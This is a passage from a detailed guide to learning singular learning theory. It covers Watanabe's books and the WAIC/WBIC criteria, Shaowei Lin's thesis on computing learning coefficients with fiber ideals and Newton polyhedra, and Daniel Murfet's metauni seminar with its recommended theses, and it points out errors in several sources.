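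Sampling noise then adds a term of about −√n ξw to a penalty of only nw⁴/8, where ξ is a standard normal random number. This pushes the posterior away from the best parameter and lowers the free energy by about 0.94 |ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3), which is 20 at n = 10,000 if ξ = 1. The usual formula, with λ = 1/4, predicts a rise of 2.3 instead.

The Fisher information of the parabola model is 1 + w², which is never zero, and no two values of w give the same distribution, so the model is regular under the definition that depends only on the model. However, the second derivative of the loss is zero at w = 0. The *Cheat Sheet* for the 2018 book helps here by separating two matrices that classical statistics treats as one. Matrix I is the average outer product of the gradients of log p(x|w), and J is the matrix of second derivatives of K, both at the best parameter. They are equal when the truth is realisable.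 In this example, I = 1 and J = 0.

The relatively finite variance condition predates the 2018 book, although *Learn about SLT* calls it new there. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) already warns that the condition fails in general when the truth is both unrealisable and singular for the model, which is likely the case for a neural network trained on real data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* says it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is in such experiments. Checking the condition is routine when the truth is known. For example, an appendix to *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* goes through the hypotheses for its own model, which is realisable. Nobody knows the true distribution q(x) for a language model, so the condition's inequality can't be checked directly.

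### What a reader can compute

WAIC estimates the average loss on new data from the training loss and the posterior variance of each observation's log-likelihood. This example again uses the data with variance 4, the ordinary model with mean w and variance 1, a flat prior and n = 100. The training loss averages 2.884 and the loss on new data averages 2.924. The variance term averages 0.040, so WAIC also averages 2.924. AIC's correction, the number of parameters divided by n, would add only 0.010, which is too small because the data vary more than the model allows.

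These are averages, and a single value of WAIC can mislead. Let G be the loss on new data minus the best possible loss, and let W be the value of WAIC minus the best parameter's loss on the sample. The survey shows that G + W = 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms, so when W is low by chance, G is high.

WBIC estimates the free energy by averaging the total loss on the data over a modified posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. The μ³ model illustrates the reason for this power, if K replaces its noisy estimate. When the likelihood is raised to a power β, the posterior average of βnK is 1/6 for large n. The average of nK is then 1/(6β), which equals (1/6) log n, or λ log n, when β = 1/log n. WBIC can be computed without knowing λ beforehand, and later methods for estimating the local learning coefficient use the same idea around one trained parameter. Another criterion,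 sBIC, doesn't average over parameters but requires a theoretical value of λ for the model.

WAIC estimates loss on new data, while WBIC estimates free energy. According to the survey, the model and prior with the lowest free energy are generally not the ones with the lowest loss on new data. Computing both scores normally takes two rounds of sampling, since each uses a different posterior. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) derives an expression for WAIC in terms of the posterior used for WBIC, and this expression is unbiased for large samples.

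Some of the published formulas contain errors, so they are worth checking before being put into code. The survey gives the formula for WAIC twice, and the second version has an extra logarithm in front of the variance. The *Cheat Sheet* gives WBIC as λ log n plus a bounded error, which omits by far the largest term, the loss at the best parameter. It also has K^(−z) instead of K^z in the zeta function.

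### The exercises

*Learn about SLT* lists the many end-of-chapter exercises as one difference between the 2018 book and the 2009 one. The online notes *Introduction to Bayesian Statistics*, which closely follow the 2018 book's first chapter, write out the calculation showing that the cross-validation loss is T(−1). This gives a fair idea of the work to be done by hand.

Let Z be the marginal likelihood of all the data and Zᵢ the marginal likelihood without Xᵢ. The prediction for Xᵢ from the other observations is Z/Zᵢ. Dividing the integrand of Z by p(Xᵢ|w) removes Xᵢ from the data, so Zᵢ/Z is the posterior average of 1/p(Xᵢ|w). Averaging its logarithm over i gives T(−1). One set of posterior samples therefore replaces n separate fits. However, if Xᵢ is an outlier, 1/p(Xᵢ|w) can be enormous for a few sampled parameters, which makes the estimate unstable.

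Readers can also reproduce the book's numerical examples. *Neural Networks and WAIC* recreates one of the book's figures in code. A network with three hidden units and nine weights labels 200 random points in the plane, and a Metropolis–Hastings sampler draws from the posteriors of candidate networks of different sizes. The code compares AIC, WAIC and cross-validation with the error on 10,000 fresh points over twenty trials. This is a good exercise because students have to get the sampler working before they can interpret any of the criteria.

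Suzuki's *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* offers more practice, using the statistical language R and Stan, a program for sampling posteriors. Springer published the first edition in 2023, though *Learn about SLT* dates it to 2019, the year Watanabe gave the lectures at Osaka that convinced Suzuki to write it. Readers who prefer Python can use the parallel edition, *WAIC and WBIC with Python Stan* (2023).

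Suzuki expects readers to know first-year university statistics, to have used WAIC and WBIC, or to be at the level of an earlier book in the same series. The 100 exercises start in chapter 2. Of these, 66 come before the chapter on algebraic geometry, which has only eight exercises. The last 14 cover WBIC, the calculation of learning coefficients, mixtures and a short section on deep learning. The book's website has abbreviated solutions and videos of 10 to 15 minutes for each chapter.

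The software's main benefit is early feedback. Watanabe leaves sampling until chapter 7, after the general theory, while Suzuki teaches it in chapter 3, before the regular case. Once students can sample, they can compute WAIC for a small model, change the prior or the sample size, and see whether the theory's prediction holds. Suzuki supplies source code for most procedures, so students can also change the method itself. However, working code can hide a weak grasp of the theory.

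Suzuki criticizes leaving the mathematics out. Watanabe's 2012 Japanese textbook on Bayesian statistics assumed no prior mathematics, and Suzuki found that it did not go deep enough to make the theory's essence clear. Suzuki expected readers to give up on it unless they had first spent a year on one of the two earlier books. The 2018 book includes many more of the proofs, but the warning also applies to anyone who reads only its chapters on models and criteria.

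### Watanabe's own course, and the short way in

Watanabe's graduate course follows an order closer to that of the 2009 book. The 2021 syllabus of *Statistical Learning Theory* has two classes each on probability, algebraic geometry, hyperfunctions and probability on function spaces before any learning theory. Likelihood, the partition function, free energy and generalisation loss then get one class each, and the last class is on applications to statistics. The course has no set textbook, and both of Watanabe's books are references. For each class, the syllabus allots about 100 minutes to preparation and 100 minutes to review.

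This is a drawback of the statistics-first route only for students who want to construct new theory, which is the course's aim. Someone who wants to apply the criteria competently has little reason to spend two classes on hyperfunctions first.

The 2022 survey *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* is a shorter option for mathematicians. It defines the Bayesian quantities, states Hironaka's theorem, and uses it to solve the problems of measuring the volume of nearly optimal parameters and defining the random function ξₙ where K is zero. The free energy formula and the theory of WAIC follow. Someone who already knows what a blow-up is can read the whole argument in one article.

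The survey also gives rules for finding λ without a new resolution. If K is a sum of functions of separate groups of parameters, with independent priors, the functions' learning coefficients add. If K is a product of such functions, λ is the smallest of their coefficients. The first rule gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for K = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, and the second gives 1/2 for K = a²b²/2, which both agree with the direct calculations. The survey has no exercises, so it suits people who can supply their own examples. It also leaves out sampling methods and assumes relatively finite variance throughout.

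### What is missing for work on neural networks

The biggest omission, as in the 2009 book, is training by gradient descent. The phase transitions in chapter 9 are changes in the Bayesian posterior. In mixture models, for example, changing the prior on the mixing proportions can move the posterior to a region with a different λ. That result doesn't show when a network will change during a training run.

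The sampling methods of chapter 7 also do not scale to language models. They are practical for nine weights, but a language model has billions, and no sampler can explore its whole posterior. WAIC and WBIC score a model as a whole, while interpretability researchers usually want to know about one trained network or one component of it. The 2018 book does not teach the further choices needed to estimate a local learning coefficient, such as how far the sampler may move from the trained weights.

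Most of the theory also assumes independent observations, and successive words in a text are not independent. Watanabe does treat cases where only the outputs are independent given the inputs, such as a time series predicted from its own past. In these cases WAIC still estimates the loss on new outputs, but leave-one-out cross-validation does not. This is a useful start for thinking about next-word prediction, but a student would have to work out the extension alone.

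Starting with Bayesian statistics gives little practice in finding the learning coefficient λ for a new model. A reader of the 2018 book can use published values of λ and estimate it by sampling in a small model, but finding an exact value usually requires a resolution of singularities.

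## Calculation first: Shaowei Lin's 2011 thesis

Lin's 2011 Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, teaches students to work out λ for a new model. Lin credits Watanabe with the theoretical foundation but writes that it proved computationally hard to apply. The main obstacle is that K(w) is an integral or sum of logarithms. General algorithms for resolving singularities exist, but on statistical examples the software of the time typically took extremely long to run and produced many coordinate patches. Lin solves this by replacing K(w) with a short list of polynomials whenever the model allows it.

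Calculation is a good place to start because it quickly shows what λ depends on. Its value changes with the true distribution, the prior, and the shape of the parameter space near its boundary, and a student can see each effect in a two-parameter example. Researchers can also test a sampling method against exact values before using it on a network whose λ is unknown.

### A coin with a hidden variable

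Lin's first example is a coin that lands heads 53 times in 100 tosses. One model assumes the coin is fair. Another gives heads an unknown probability ω, with a uniform prior. A third adds a hidden step in which someone first flips a coloured coin that comes up blue with probability t. They then toss a fair coin if it shows blue, or a coin with heads probability ω if it shows red. The probability of heads is then t/2 + (1 − t)ω.

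| Model | Parameters | Maximum likelihood | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 7.89 × 10⁻³¹ | 7.89 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Biased coin | 1 | 9.45 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.17 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Hidden colour | 2 | 9.45 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.3 × 10⁻³¹ |

Lin compares two models, a fair coin and a biased coin with parameter ω, to show how maximum likelihood overfits. Maximum likelihood selects the biased coin because setting ω to 0.53 fits the data best. The marginal likelihood of the biased coin averages over all values of ω, most of which predict the data badly, so the fair coin's marginal likelihood is nearly seven times higher.

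The last row of the table, which comes from direct integration, is more surprising. The hidden-colour model's marginal likelihood is almost three times that of the biased coin, although it fits no better and has an extra parameter, so a penalty that counts parameters would rank it lower. Uniform priors on t and ω put much more weight on nearly fair coins than a uniform prior on the heads probability does. The hidden-colour model is singular because changing t has no effect when ω is 1/2, and changing ω has no effect when t is 1.

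The Fisher information values in this example are wrong. For the biased coin, for instance, Lin gives 1 where the correct value is 1/(ω(1 − ω)).

### The integral from the talks

Suppose now that exactly half of N tosses are heads. With x = 2ω − 1 and y = 1 − t, the hidden-colour model gives heads the probability (1 + xy)/2 and tails (1 − xy)/2. Its likelihood, relative to that of a fair coin, is (1 − x²y²)^(N/2). Positive and negative values of x contribute equally, so the average over the prior is

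Z(N) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) dx dy

Lin opened a December 2011 talk, *Singular Learning Theory*, with this integral and asked whether a change of coordinates could turn it into a Gaussian one. The usual Gaussian approximation, which for two parameters would suggest that Z(N) shrinks like 1/N, doesn't apply here because it needs a single peak, and this integrand equals 1 along both axes. The second derivatives of the integrand's logarithm are all zero at the origin.

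The correct rate takes only a few lines. The integrand depends on x and y only through their product v. As in the earlier model with mean ab, the probability that the product is below v is v(1 − log v), so v has density −log v. Therefore

Z(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − v²)^(N/2) (−log v) dv

For large N, only values of v around 1/√N or smaller matter. Setting v = s/√N turns the first factor into approximately exp(−s²/2) and the second into ½ log N − log s, which gives

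Z(N) ≈ N^(−1/2) ∫₀^∞ exp(−s²/2) (½ log N − log s) ds

The integral of exp(−s²/2) over positive s is √(π/2), and half of that is √(π/8). The leading term is therefore

Z(N) ≈ √(π/8) N^(−1/2) log N

The general law is n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The leading term is not very accurate at ordinary sample sizes. At N = 100 it gives 0.289, while the integral is 0.367. Keeping the log s part replaces log N with log N + 1.27 and gives 0.368. The slides of Lin's talks also list lower-order terms, but these are unreliable. The next term in the slides amounts to adding 0.52 to log N instead of 1.27, which would give 0.321.

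### From K(w) to a list of polynomials

Lin calls a model regularly parametrised if it is a regular model whose parameters u₁, …, u_k are functions of new parameters w. The hidden-colour model qualifies because it is the biased-coin model with heads probability t/2 + (1 − t)ω. Discrete models and multivariate normal models also qualify if their probabilities, means or covariances are polynomials in w, and these include many models with hidden variables.

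Let û₁, …, û_k be the true values of the regular parameters. The differences uᵢ(w) − ûᵢ are all zero exactly when w is a true parameter. The fiber ideal is the set of all functions one can make by multiplying these differences by analytic functions and adding the results. Any list of functions f₁, …, f_r that produces the same set is a list of generators. Lin's theorem is that λ and m for the model are the same as for

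f₁(w)² + … + f_r(w)²

whichever generators one chooses. The proof has two main steps:

- The base model is regular, so near the truth K is close to a positive definite quadratic function of the differences uᵢ − ûᵢ. It therefore lies between two constant multiples of their sum of squares. Multiplying K by a constant only rescales ε in the volume law, which leaves λ and m unchanged.
- If a function g equals h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g² by (h₁² + … + h_r²)(f₁² + … + f_r²). The functions hᵢ are bounded on a compact parameter set. Two lists of generators therefore have sums of squares that differ by at most constant factors.

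*What is Singular Learning Theory?* (Lin, 2011) introduces ideals with the polynomials y − x² and y, which make a good first exercise. If these are the means of two independent normal observations with variance 1, and both true means are 0, then K = ((y − x²)² + y²)/2. Subtracting the second polynomial from the first leaves −x², so x² and y generate the same ideal, and x⁴ + y² can replace K when computing λ. The learning coefficients of x⁴ and y² are 1/4 and 1/2. Because the two terms involve separate parameters, their coefficients add, which gives λ = 3/4 without a blow-up.

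The only true parameter in this model is (0, 0). The same is true of the regular model with means x and y, but that model has λ = 1. So knowing where K is zero is not enough to find λ. The ideal contains the missing information, since it includes x² but not x.

The thesis is inconsistent about a factor of two. Lin defines the real log canonical threshold of an ideal so that it equals 2λ, and the theorem in chapter 1 includes this factor. The abstract omits it and equates the learning coefficient with the threshold of the fiber ideal, which would give a learning coefficient of 3/2 in the exercise above. Lin also writes θ for the multiplicity m.

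### Newton polyhedra

When the generators are monomials, a drawing is enough to find λ. In two dimensions, you plot each monomial xᵃyᵇ at the point (a, b), add the quadrant above and to the right of each point, and take the convex hull of the result, which is called the Newton polyhedron. The diagonal from the origin enters the polyhedron at (l, l). If the prior is positive and the true parameter is an interior point, placed at the origin, then λ = 1/(2l). The multiplicity m is 1 if the diagonal enters through an edge and 2 if it enters at a corner. In higher dimensions, m is the number of dimensions minus the dimension of the face that the diagonal hits.

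For the integral above, the fiber ideal is generated by xy. The polyhedron is a quadrant with its corner at (1, 1), so l = 1, λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as before. For a normal model whose mean is a product of three parameters, the corner is at (1, 1, 1), and λ is still 1/2 but m = 3.

Lin (2011), in *Computing integral asymptotics using toric blow-ups of ideals*, has a richer example with generators x⁴, x²y, xy³ and y⁴. The diagonal enters through the edge from (2, 1) to (0, 4), at l = 8/5, so λ = 5/16 and m = 1. The point (1, 3) lies above this edge, so the generator xy³ does not affect the answer. If the prior is proportional to x near the origin, the ray runs in the direction (2, 1) instead of (1, 1) and enters at the corner (2, 1), with l = 1, so λ rises to 1/2 and m to 2. In general, a prior proportional to xᵖy^q gives the direction (p + 1, q + 1), and l is the multiple of that vector at which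 the ray enters.

For other ideals, the drawing gives only an upper bound. For example, the generators x + y and y² give the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The diagonal enters at l = 1/2, so λ ≤ 1. But with z = x + y as a new coordinate, the generators become z and y², and λ = 3/4. The first drawing overestimates λ because x + y is also zero away from the axes, which the exponents alone do not show.

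Lin gives a condition that rules out such cases. For each bounded face of the polyhedron, the student keeps only the terms of the generators that lie on it. The bound is exact if, for every face, the remaining polynomials have no common zero with all coordinates non-zero. Monomial ideals always pass this test. In the example, the face from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves x + y, which is zero at (1, −1), so the test fails. When the test fails, the student has to look for better coordinates, and finding them takes the most skill.

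One corollary bounds λ using only first derivatives. If the matrix of derivatives of the generators has rank r at a true parameter in the interior, and the prior is positive there, then λ ≤ (d + r)/4. The bound is exact for a regular model, where it gives d/2, and for a normal model with mean ab at the origin, where it gives 1/2. For the model with mean μ³ it gives 1/4, above the true value of 1/6.

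### Exact values, boundaries and constants

Chapter 1 of the thesis covers fiber ideals, and chapter 4 covers Newton polyhedra. Chapter 2, written with Bernd Sturmfels and Zhiqiang Xu, shows how to compute the marginal likelihood exactly for mixtures of two independence models with discrete data and a uniform prior. In this case the marginal likelihood is a rational number, and Lin and his coauthors compute it by expanding the likelihood into monomials and integrating each one. In one example with 40 observations, a naive upper bound is 332 million monomials, but only 3.9 million occur.

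The method suits only small samples. For a model of four tosses of a coin chosen at random from two biased coins, the computation took 3.3 seconds with 110 observations and 98 seconds with 300. Lin estimates that 5,000 observations could take more than 13 days. But the exact values are useful for checking the theory. The coin model has three parameters, and λ = 3/4 when the truth is a fair coin. The exact free energies grow at the rate this predicts.

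Chapter 3 covers parameter spaces with boundaries, which arise whenever the parameters are probabilities. The integral of (xy²)^(−z) over a small triangle at the origin has its smallest pole at 2/3 if the triangle is where x ≤ y, and at 1/2 if it is where y ≤ x, so the pole depends on the region as well as on the function and the point. The chapter also proves that the coefficient for a whole parameter space is the smallest of the coefficients for small neighbourhoods of its points. This is useful background for the LLC, which is one of those local coefficients.

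The main statistical example, at the end of chapter 4, uses a table of 132 patients with schizophrenia, sorted into three groups by how often relatives visited and three by length of hospital stay. The model has nine parameters and assumes two hidden types of patient, with visits and length of stay independent within each type. If visits and length of stay are also independent across all patients, λ = 5/2. Otherwise λ is usually 7/2, but it rises to 4 or 9/2 for certain patterns of zeros in the table of true probabilities. Lin notes that the calculation would have been much easier without the boundary of the parameter space, at interior points alone.

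The exact log marginal likelihood of the patient data is −273.19. The approximation with λ = 7/2 gives −275.91 and BIC gives −278.36, so using the learning coefficient roughly halves the error. Lin's 2011 slides show the BIC penalty as (9/2) log N, which would give −280.80, but the reported BIC figure matches the 4 log N used in the thesis. Most introductions to the theory have no comparison like this on real data, although a single table is weak evidence of how well the approximation works in general.

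Much of the remaining error comes from terms that do not grow with N, and chapter 5 shows how to calculate the constant in front of the leading term. For the hidden-colour model, suppose the proportion of heads is q, with q above 1/2. Then λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and the average over the prior, relative to the maximum likelihood, is about

√(2πq(1 − q)) log(1/(2q − 1)) N^(−1/2)

With 53 heads in 100 tosses, this is 0.352. Multiplying by the maximum likelihood gives 3.3 × 10⁻³¹, which matches the table of coin models. As q approaches 1/2, the constant grows without limit. If q = 1/2 + 1/N, the logarithm is log(N/2), and the result again behaves like N^(−1/2) log N. Lin uses this to answer the objection that real data almost never fall exactly on a singular case.

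### What the thesis assumes and leaves out

The proofs in chapters 4 and 5 rely on ideals, convex polyhedra and some toric geometry, which builds changes of variables out of monomials. To use the results for calculation, a student only needs to know what an ideal is, how to simplify its generators, and how to draw a convex hull. For the algebra, Lin recommends the textbook *Ideals, Varieties, and Algorithms* by Cox, Little and O'Shea.

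Lin states Watanabe's free energy theorem and the standard form of the log likelihood ratio but leaves the probabilistic arguments to the 2009 book. A student can therefore calculate λ correctly for a model without knowing why the randomness of the data doesn't change it. The thesis focuses on the marginal likelihood throughout and omits the theory of loss on new data. It uses sampling mainly for comparison with exact results and doesn't teach students to run a sampler. The theorem on fiber ideals also requires the true distribution to be realisable.

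The main limit for work on deep networks is the requirement that the model be regularly parametrised. Deep linear networks can meet it. Their output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input, and the entries of that product are polynomials in the weights and serve as the parameters of an ordinary linear regression. Networks with a nonlinear activation function such as tanh usually have no comparable small regular model. Networks with ReLU activations, which are zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, are not even analytic in their weights. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so in principle it could be treated as an enormous discrete model, but nobody could simplify the resulting list of functions by hand. The thesis is therefore more useful to interpretability researchers as a source of small test cases than as a way to find λ for the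 networks they study.

### The talks as a way in

The November 2011 slides, *What is Singular Learning Theory?*, are the easiest place to start. They explain ideals and their solution sets from the beginning, and introduce Gröbner bases, a standard form for systems of polynomial equations, by comparing them with row reduction in linear algebra. The December slides cover similar material but are organised around the integral of (1 − x²y²)^(N/2), which makes them a good second reading. The October slides on toric blow-ups are for people who already know algebraic geometry.

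Readers from machine learning may prefer Lin's *Studying Model Asymptotics with Singular Learning Theory* (2012), which begins with penalised linear regression and BIC. One slide covers error on new data and WAIC, which partly fills one of the gaps in the thesis. Lin also proposes penalising each parameter by its own local coefficient times log N, about a decade before alignment researchers began to estimate such coefficients in neural networks. The notation for the prior differs from that of the thesis, so a constant prior in two dimensions is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

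After one or two of these talks, a student can read chapter 1 of the thesis and work through the coin example in full, then learn the rules and polyhedra in the first two sections of chapter 4. The patient data make a hard final exercise, and a student can sensibly attempt only the interior cases at first. Chapters 2, 3 and 5 can wait until a problem has a boundary or requires an exact integral or a constant.

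## Reading the theory together: the Melbourne seminar on metauni

Daniel Murfet's seminar on metauni is the longest-running attempt to learn the theory in a regular group. Someone reading Watanabe or Lin alone can spend days stuck on one line, and may not be able to tell whether a step is hard or misprinted. In a group, someone else may know the background the reader lacks, and an expert can say which steps matter and which to accept for now. Meeting weekly also keeps people going through chapters whose purpose they can't yet see.

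### The place

Murfet works at the University of Melbourne and used to give talks mostly on algebraic geometry and logic. According to the history on its home page, metauni was founded on 11 January 2021 and held its first public event eleven days later. Anyone may join. Participants walk around a 3D world in Roblox, talk by voice and write on shared boards. They organise the events on the chat service Discord. The boards have kept their contents between sessions since December 2021, and people can also open them in a web browser. Snikkers, one of the developers, has worked on a replay system that records the speaker's voice and the writing as it appears.

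On 8 May 2025 the singular learning theory seminar, from 16:00 to 17:30, was the only event still running. The others were off or on hiatus, including an introduction to statistical mechanics and an AI safety reading group that would have suited newcomers. The schedule gives times in UTC+11, but Melbourne is on UTC+10 in May, so visitors from abroad who rely on the listed offset could be an hour off.

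It is unclear whether the seminar still meets in 2026. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists three "SLT Seminar" recordings from May to July 2025, the last a talk by Timaeus' director, Jesse Hoogland. It lists no later ones, although it continues into January 2026. These recordings may or may not belong to the metauni series. The description of a Google Groups mailing list, Singular Learning Theory Seminar, also mentions a weekly meeting of students, faculty and industry guests, but gives no location. Anyone hoping to attend can ask on the metauni Discord first.

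### The syllabus

Listings of reposted videos, such as *Singular Learning Theory*, give titles for 23 of the first 25 sessions. The recordings total about 28 hours. The third column of this table is inferred from the titles.

| Sessions | Topics | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | What learning is, Fisher information, singular models, neural networks and the posterior | Watanabe |
| 4, 6, 8 | From analytic to algebraic, Gröbner bases | Lin, and Spencer Wong's thesis |
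| 5, 7 | Density of states, asymptotics of the free energy | Watanabe |
| 9 | Regularly parametrised models | Lin |
| 10, 12, 13 | Bounding the partition function, main theorems 1 and 2 | Watanabe |
| 14, 16, 24 | Rank of a network, geometry of tanh networks | Mostly new |
| 17, 18 | Entropy, the Kraft–McMillan theorem | Information theory |
| 19 | Learning curves and the renormalisable condition | Watanabe |
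| 20–22 | Scaling laws, in-context learning, open problems | Deep learning research |
| 23 | Newton diagrams | Lin |
| 25 | Jet schemes | Algebraic geometry |

The two main theorems are presumably the standard form of the log likelihood ratio and the free energy formula, so the group had reached the core of the 2009 book by session 13. It had already met the free energy in session 7. The group alternated between Watanabe's analysis and Lin's algebra, so the students saw uses for the theory while still learning the proofs.

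The step from analytic to algebraic matters because Lin's theorem on fiber ideals doesn't cover most networks with nonlinear activations. Take a network with two tanh units and no biases,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

with normal noise, and suppose the true function is zero. Expanding f in powers of x gives coefficients proportional to

p₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, p₂ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³, p₃ = a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵

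and so on. All of them have to vanish, which looks like infinitely many conditions. But p₃ = (b₁² + b₂²)p₂ − b₁²b₂²p₁, and the same rule produces every later coefficient from the two before it. The first two therefore generate the whole ideal, and near the origin p₁² + p₂² can replace K.

Setting b₁ = st, b₂ = s and c = a₁t + a₂ turns the generators into sc and s³a₁t(t² − 1), with Jacobian |s|. Points with s around δ and c around δ² have K of about δ⁶ and fill a volume of about δ⁴. This gives λ = 4/6 = 2/3, and a check with Lin's polyhedron confirms that no other scaling gives a smaller value. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2.

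Sessions 17 and 18 reinterpret the free energy as a message length, which programmers may find easier to picture than a partition function. The Kraft–McMillan theorem states that a uniquely decodable binary code with word lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−ℓᵢ) is at most 1. Every such code corresponds to a probability distribution, possibly with some probability left over, and a good code gives an outcome of probability p about −log₂ p bits. The free energy divided by log 2 is then the length in bits of a message that transmits the data using the model. For the two normal models at n = 10,000, the difference between λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/6 is about 4.4 bits.

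Session 25 covered jet schemes, which count the short curves along which a function nearly vanishes. For K proportional to μ⁶, let μ(t) = a₀ + a₁t + … + a₅t⁵ and require that μ(t)⁶ have no terms below t⁶. This happens exactly when a₀ = 0, so five of the six coefficients are free, and λ = 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. In general, one has to compare curves of every length. The method also works over the complex numbers, where the threshold can be smaller than λ. For three independent normal means, the threshold is 1 and λ is 3/2.

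The later sessions moved towards current research. In the *Singular Learning Theory* listing, session 37 was the first part of a discussion of the theory and alignment, and session 47 covered phase transitions in deep linear networks.

### The introductory paper

The group's own introduction to the theory predates the seminar. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, invited deep learning researchers to use the theory (journal version under the same title: Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022). The preprint summarises the theory in about three pages, then argues that λ is the right count of effective parameters, that averaging over the posterior predicts better than choosing one parameter, and that simpler true functions have lower λ.

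The best part for a newcomer is on flat minima. Many deep learning researchers believe that networks generalise better when the loss curves gently around the trained weights. Suppose K = c₁w₁² + … + c_kw_k² near a true parameter, with no dependence on the other weights. The volume where K < t is then proportional to t^(k/2)/√(c₁ … c_k), so the number of curved directions sets the exponent and the curvatures change only the constant. Making one curvature a hundred times smaller lowers the free energy by 2.3 at any large sample size. Setting that curvature to zero lowers it by about ½ log n, which is 4.6 at n = 10,000 and keeps growing. A nearby sentence mistakenly equates λ with the "volume codimension", which should be 2λ.

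The preprint also shows that ReLU networks are singular at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged, so the Fisher information matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

The experiments are less convincing. In the first, Murfet and colleagues trained small networks, froze the early layers and sampled only the weights of the last layer or the last two. They measured how steeply the excess loss rose with 1/n, a slope that would equal λ for full Bayesian prediction. In one architecture the slope was 5.3 for the single trained set of weights and about 3.1 for either kind of sampling. Sampling gave a lower slope in all four architectures, which is decent evidence that averaging over even some of the weights helps.

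In the same experiment, the Gaussian (Laplace) approximation had slopes above 1,000 in the last layer alone, where Murfet and colleagues had expected it to be sound. With the earlier layers frozen, the output is linear in the last layer's weights, so given normal noise and a normal prior, the posterior is exactly Gaussian and the approximation should do well. These slopes probably come from how the approximation was computed, and they are poor evidence about singularities.

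In the second experiment, a ReLU network with five hidden units and 21 parameters learned functions built from three, four or five units. The estimates of λ rose as predicted, from 0.526 to 0.540 to 0.555, but each increase was smaller than most of the reported standard deviations, which were around 0.02.

The values look far too low. Murfet and colleagues note that a quadratic K would give λ = 8 in the five-unit case, and conclude that K is not quadratic there. But changing one unit's weights can add any linear function plus a constant on the active side of that unit's boundary line, which is three independent changes. The five lines are all different, so the units give 15 independent changes, and the output constant adds one more. K is therefore quadratic in 16 directions and flat in the other five, which makes λ equal to 8. The output constant alone would contribute 1/2, so the sampler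 may have spent most of its time where the hidden units were inactive. With 1,000 observations and a very wide prior, that simpler region can dominate. This example would suit a seminar session, because the published conclusion is plausible and the error is easy to miss when reading alone.

The preprint ends with three open problems: how training by gradient descent relates to the posterior, how to estimate λ for large networks, and what happens when the truth is unrealisable. The third includes the question of whether the power laws of language-model training reflect unrealisable truths. Session 20 on the *Singular Learning Theory* list returned to scaling laws, and session 22 was entirely about open problems.

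### Four theses

The Rising Sea, Murfet's website, lists the four master's theses that the seminar recommends as introductions. Two date from October 2021 and probably predate the numbered sessions. Session 20 was in late 2022, so if the sessions were fortnightly, the first was in early 2022. The seminar could draw on these two theses, which show what the group around Murfet was already working on, but they aren't evidence that the seminar produces researchers.

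Liam Carroll's *Phase transitions in neural networks* is about what a phase transition means for a network. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll reports finding both first-order and second-order transitions in the posterior of small ReLU networks. In physics, the first derivative of the free energy jumps in a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the first derivative is continuous and the second derivative jumps. Carroll produced the transitions by gradually changing the true distribution, not by training. The thesis is the best of the four for someone who wants pictures and experiments, since the sampling code is public and a talk Carroll gave to fellow master's students was recorded. Carroll later turned its main lessons into the written sequence *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*.

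Tom Waring's *Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and semantics* applies the theory to computer programs. A program here is a string of letters on the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. Replacing each letter with a probability distribution over letters makes the program's error a smooth function, and the programs that work become its zeros. Two programs with the same output can then have different learning coefficients, which can separate algorithms that can't be distinguished by ordinary testing. Most newcomers will get more from the informal appendix, which explains how to blow up singularities and calculate λ. Murfet gave a seminar talk on a related paper, *Programs as Singularities*, in July 2025.

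Wong's thesis, *From Analytic to Algebraic*, finished in May 2022, studies the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks. Sessions 4 and 8 have the same title, so a reader can use their recordings alongside the thesis. It is the natural choice for someone who has worked through Lin and wants to move from examples with coins and tables of patients to networks. The tanh calculation above is a fair test of whether a reader is ready for it.

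Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, from October 2022, is about which parameters give the same function. It requires much less geometry than the others. Farrugia-Roberts presented it in session 24, which lasts an hour and 44 minutes. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, a later paper by Farrugia-Roberts, gives the basic picture. Almost all parameters have only simple equivalents, but a vanishingly small minority, called reducible parameters, have redundant units and many more equivalents. For example, if both units of the tanh network have the same b, the function depends only on a₁ + a₂, so a whole line of parameters gives the same function.

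The rank of a parameter is the smallest number of hidden units that can compute its function. In this example the rank is 1 unless b or the sum is zero. *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for computing it. Rank is a useful first measure of redundancy, but it doesn't determine λ, which also depends on how fast K increases with distance from the equivalent parameters.

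### Joining late

The seminar assumes roughly master's-level mathematics. Gröbner bases come up in session 6, and jet schemes are unfamiliar even to many mathematicians. Murfet's group taught an introductory algebraic geometry class on metauni in June 2022, which suggests some participants needed one. The website also has notes from a March 2021 talk introducing singularity theory.

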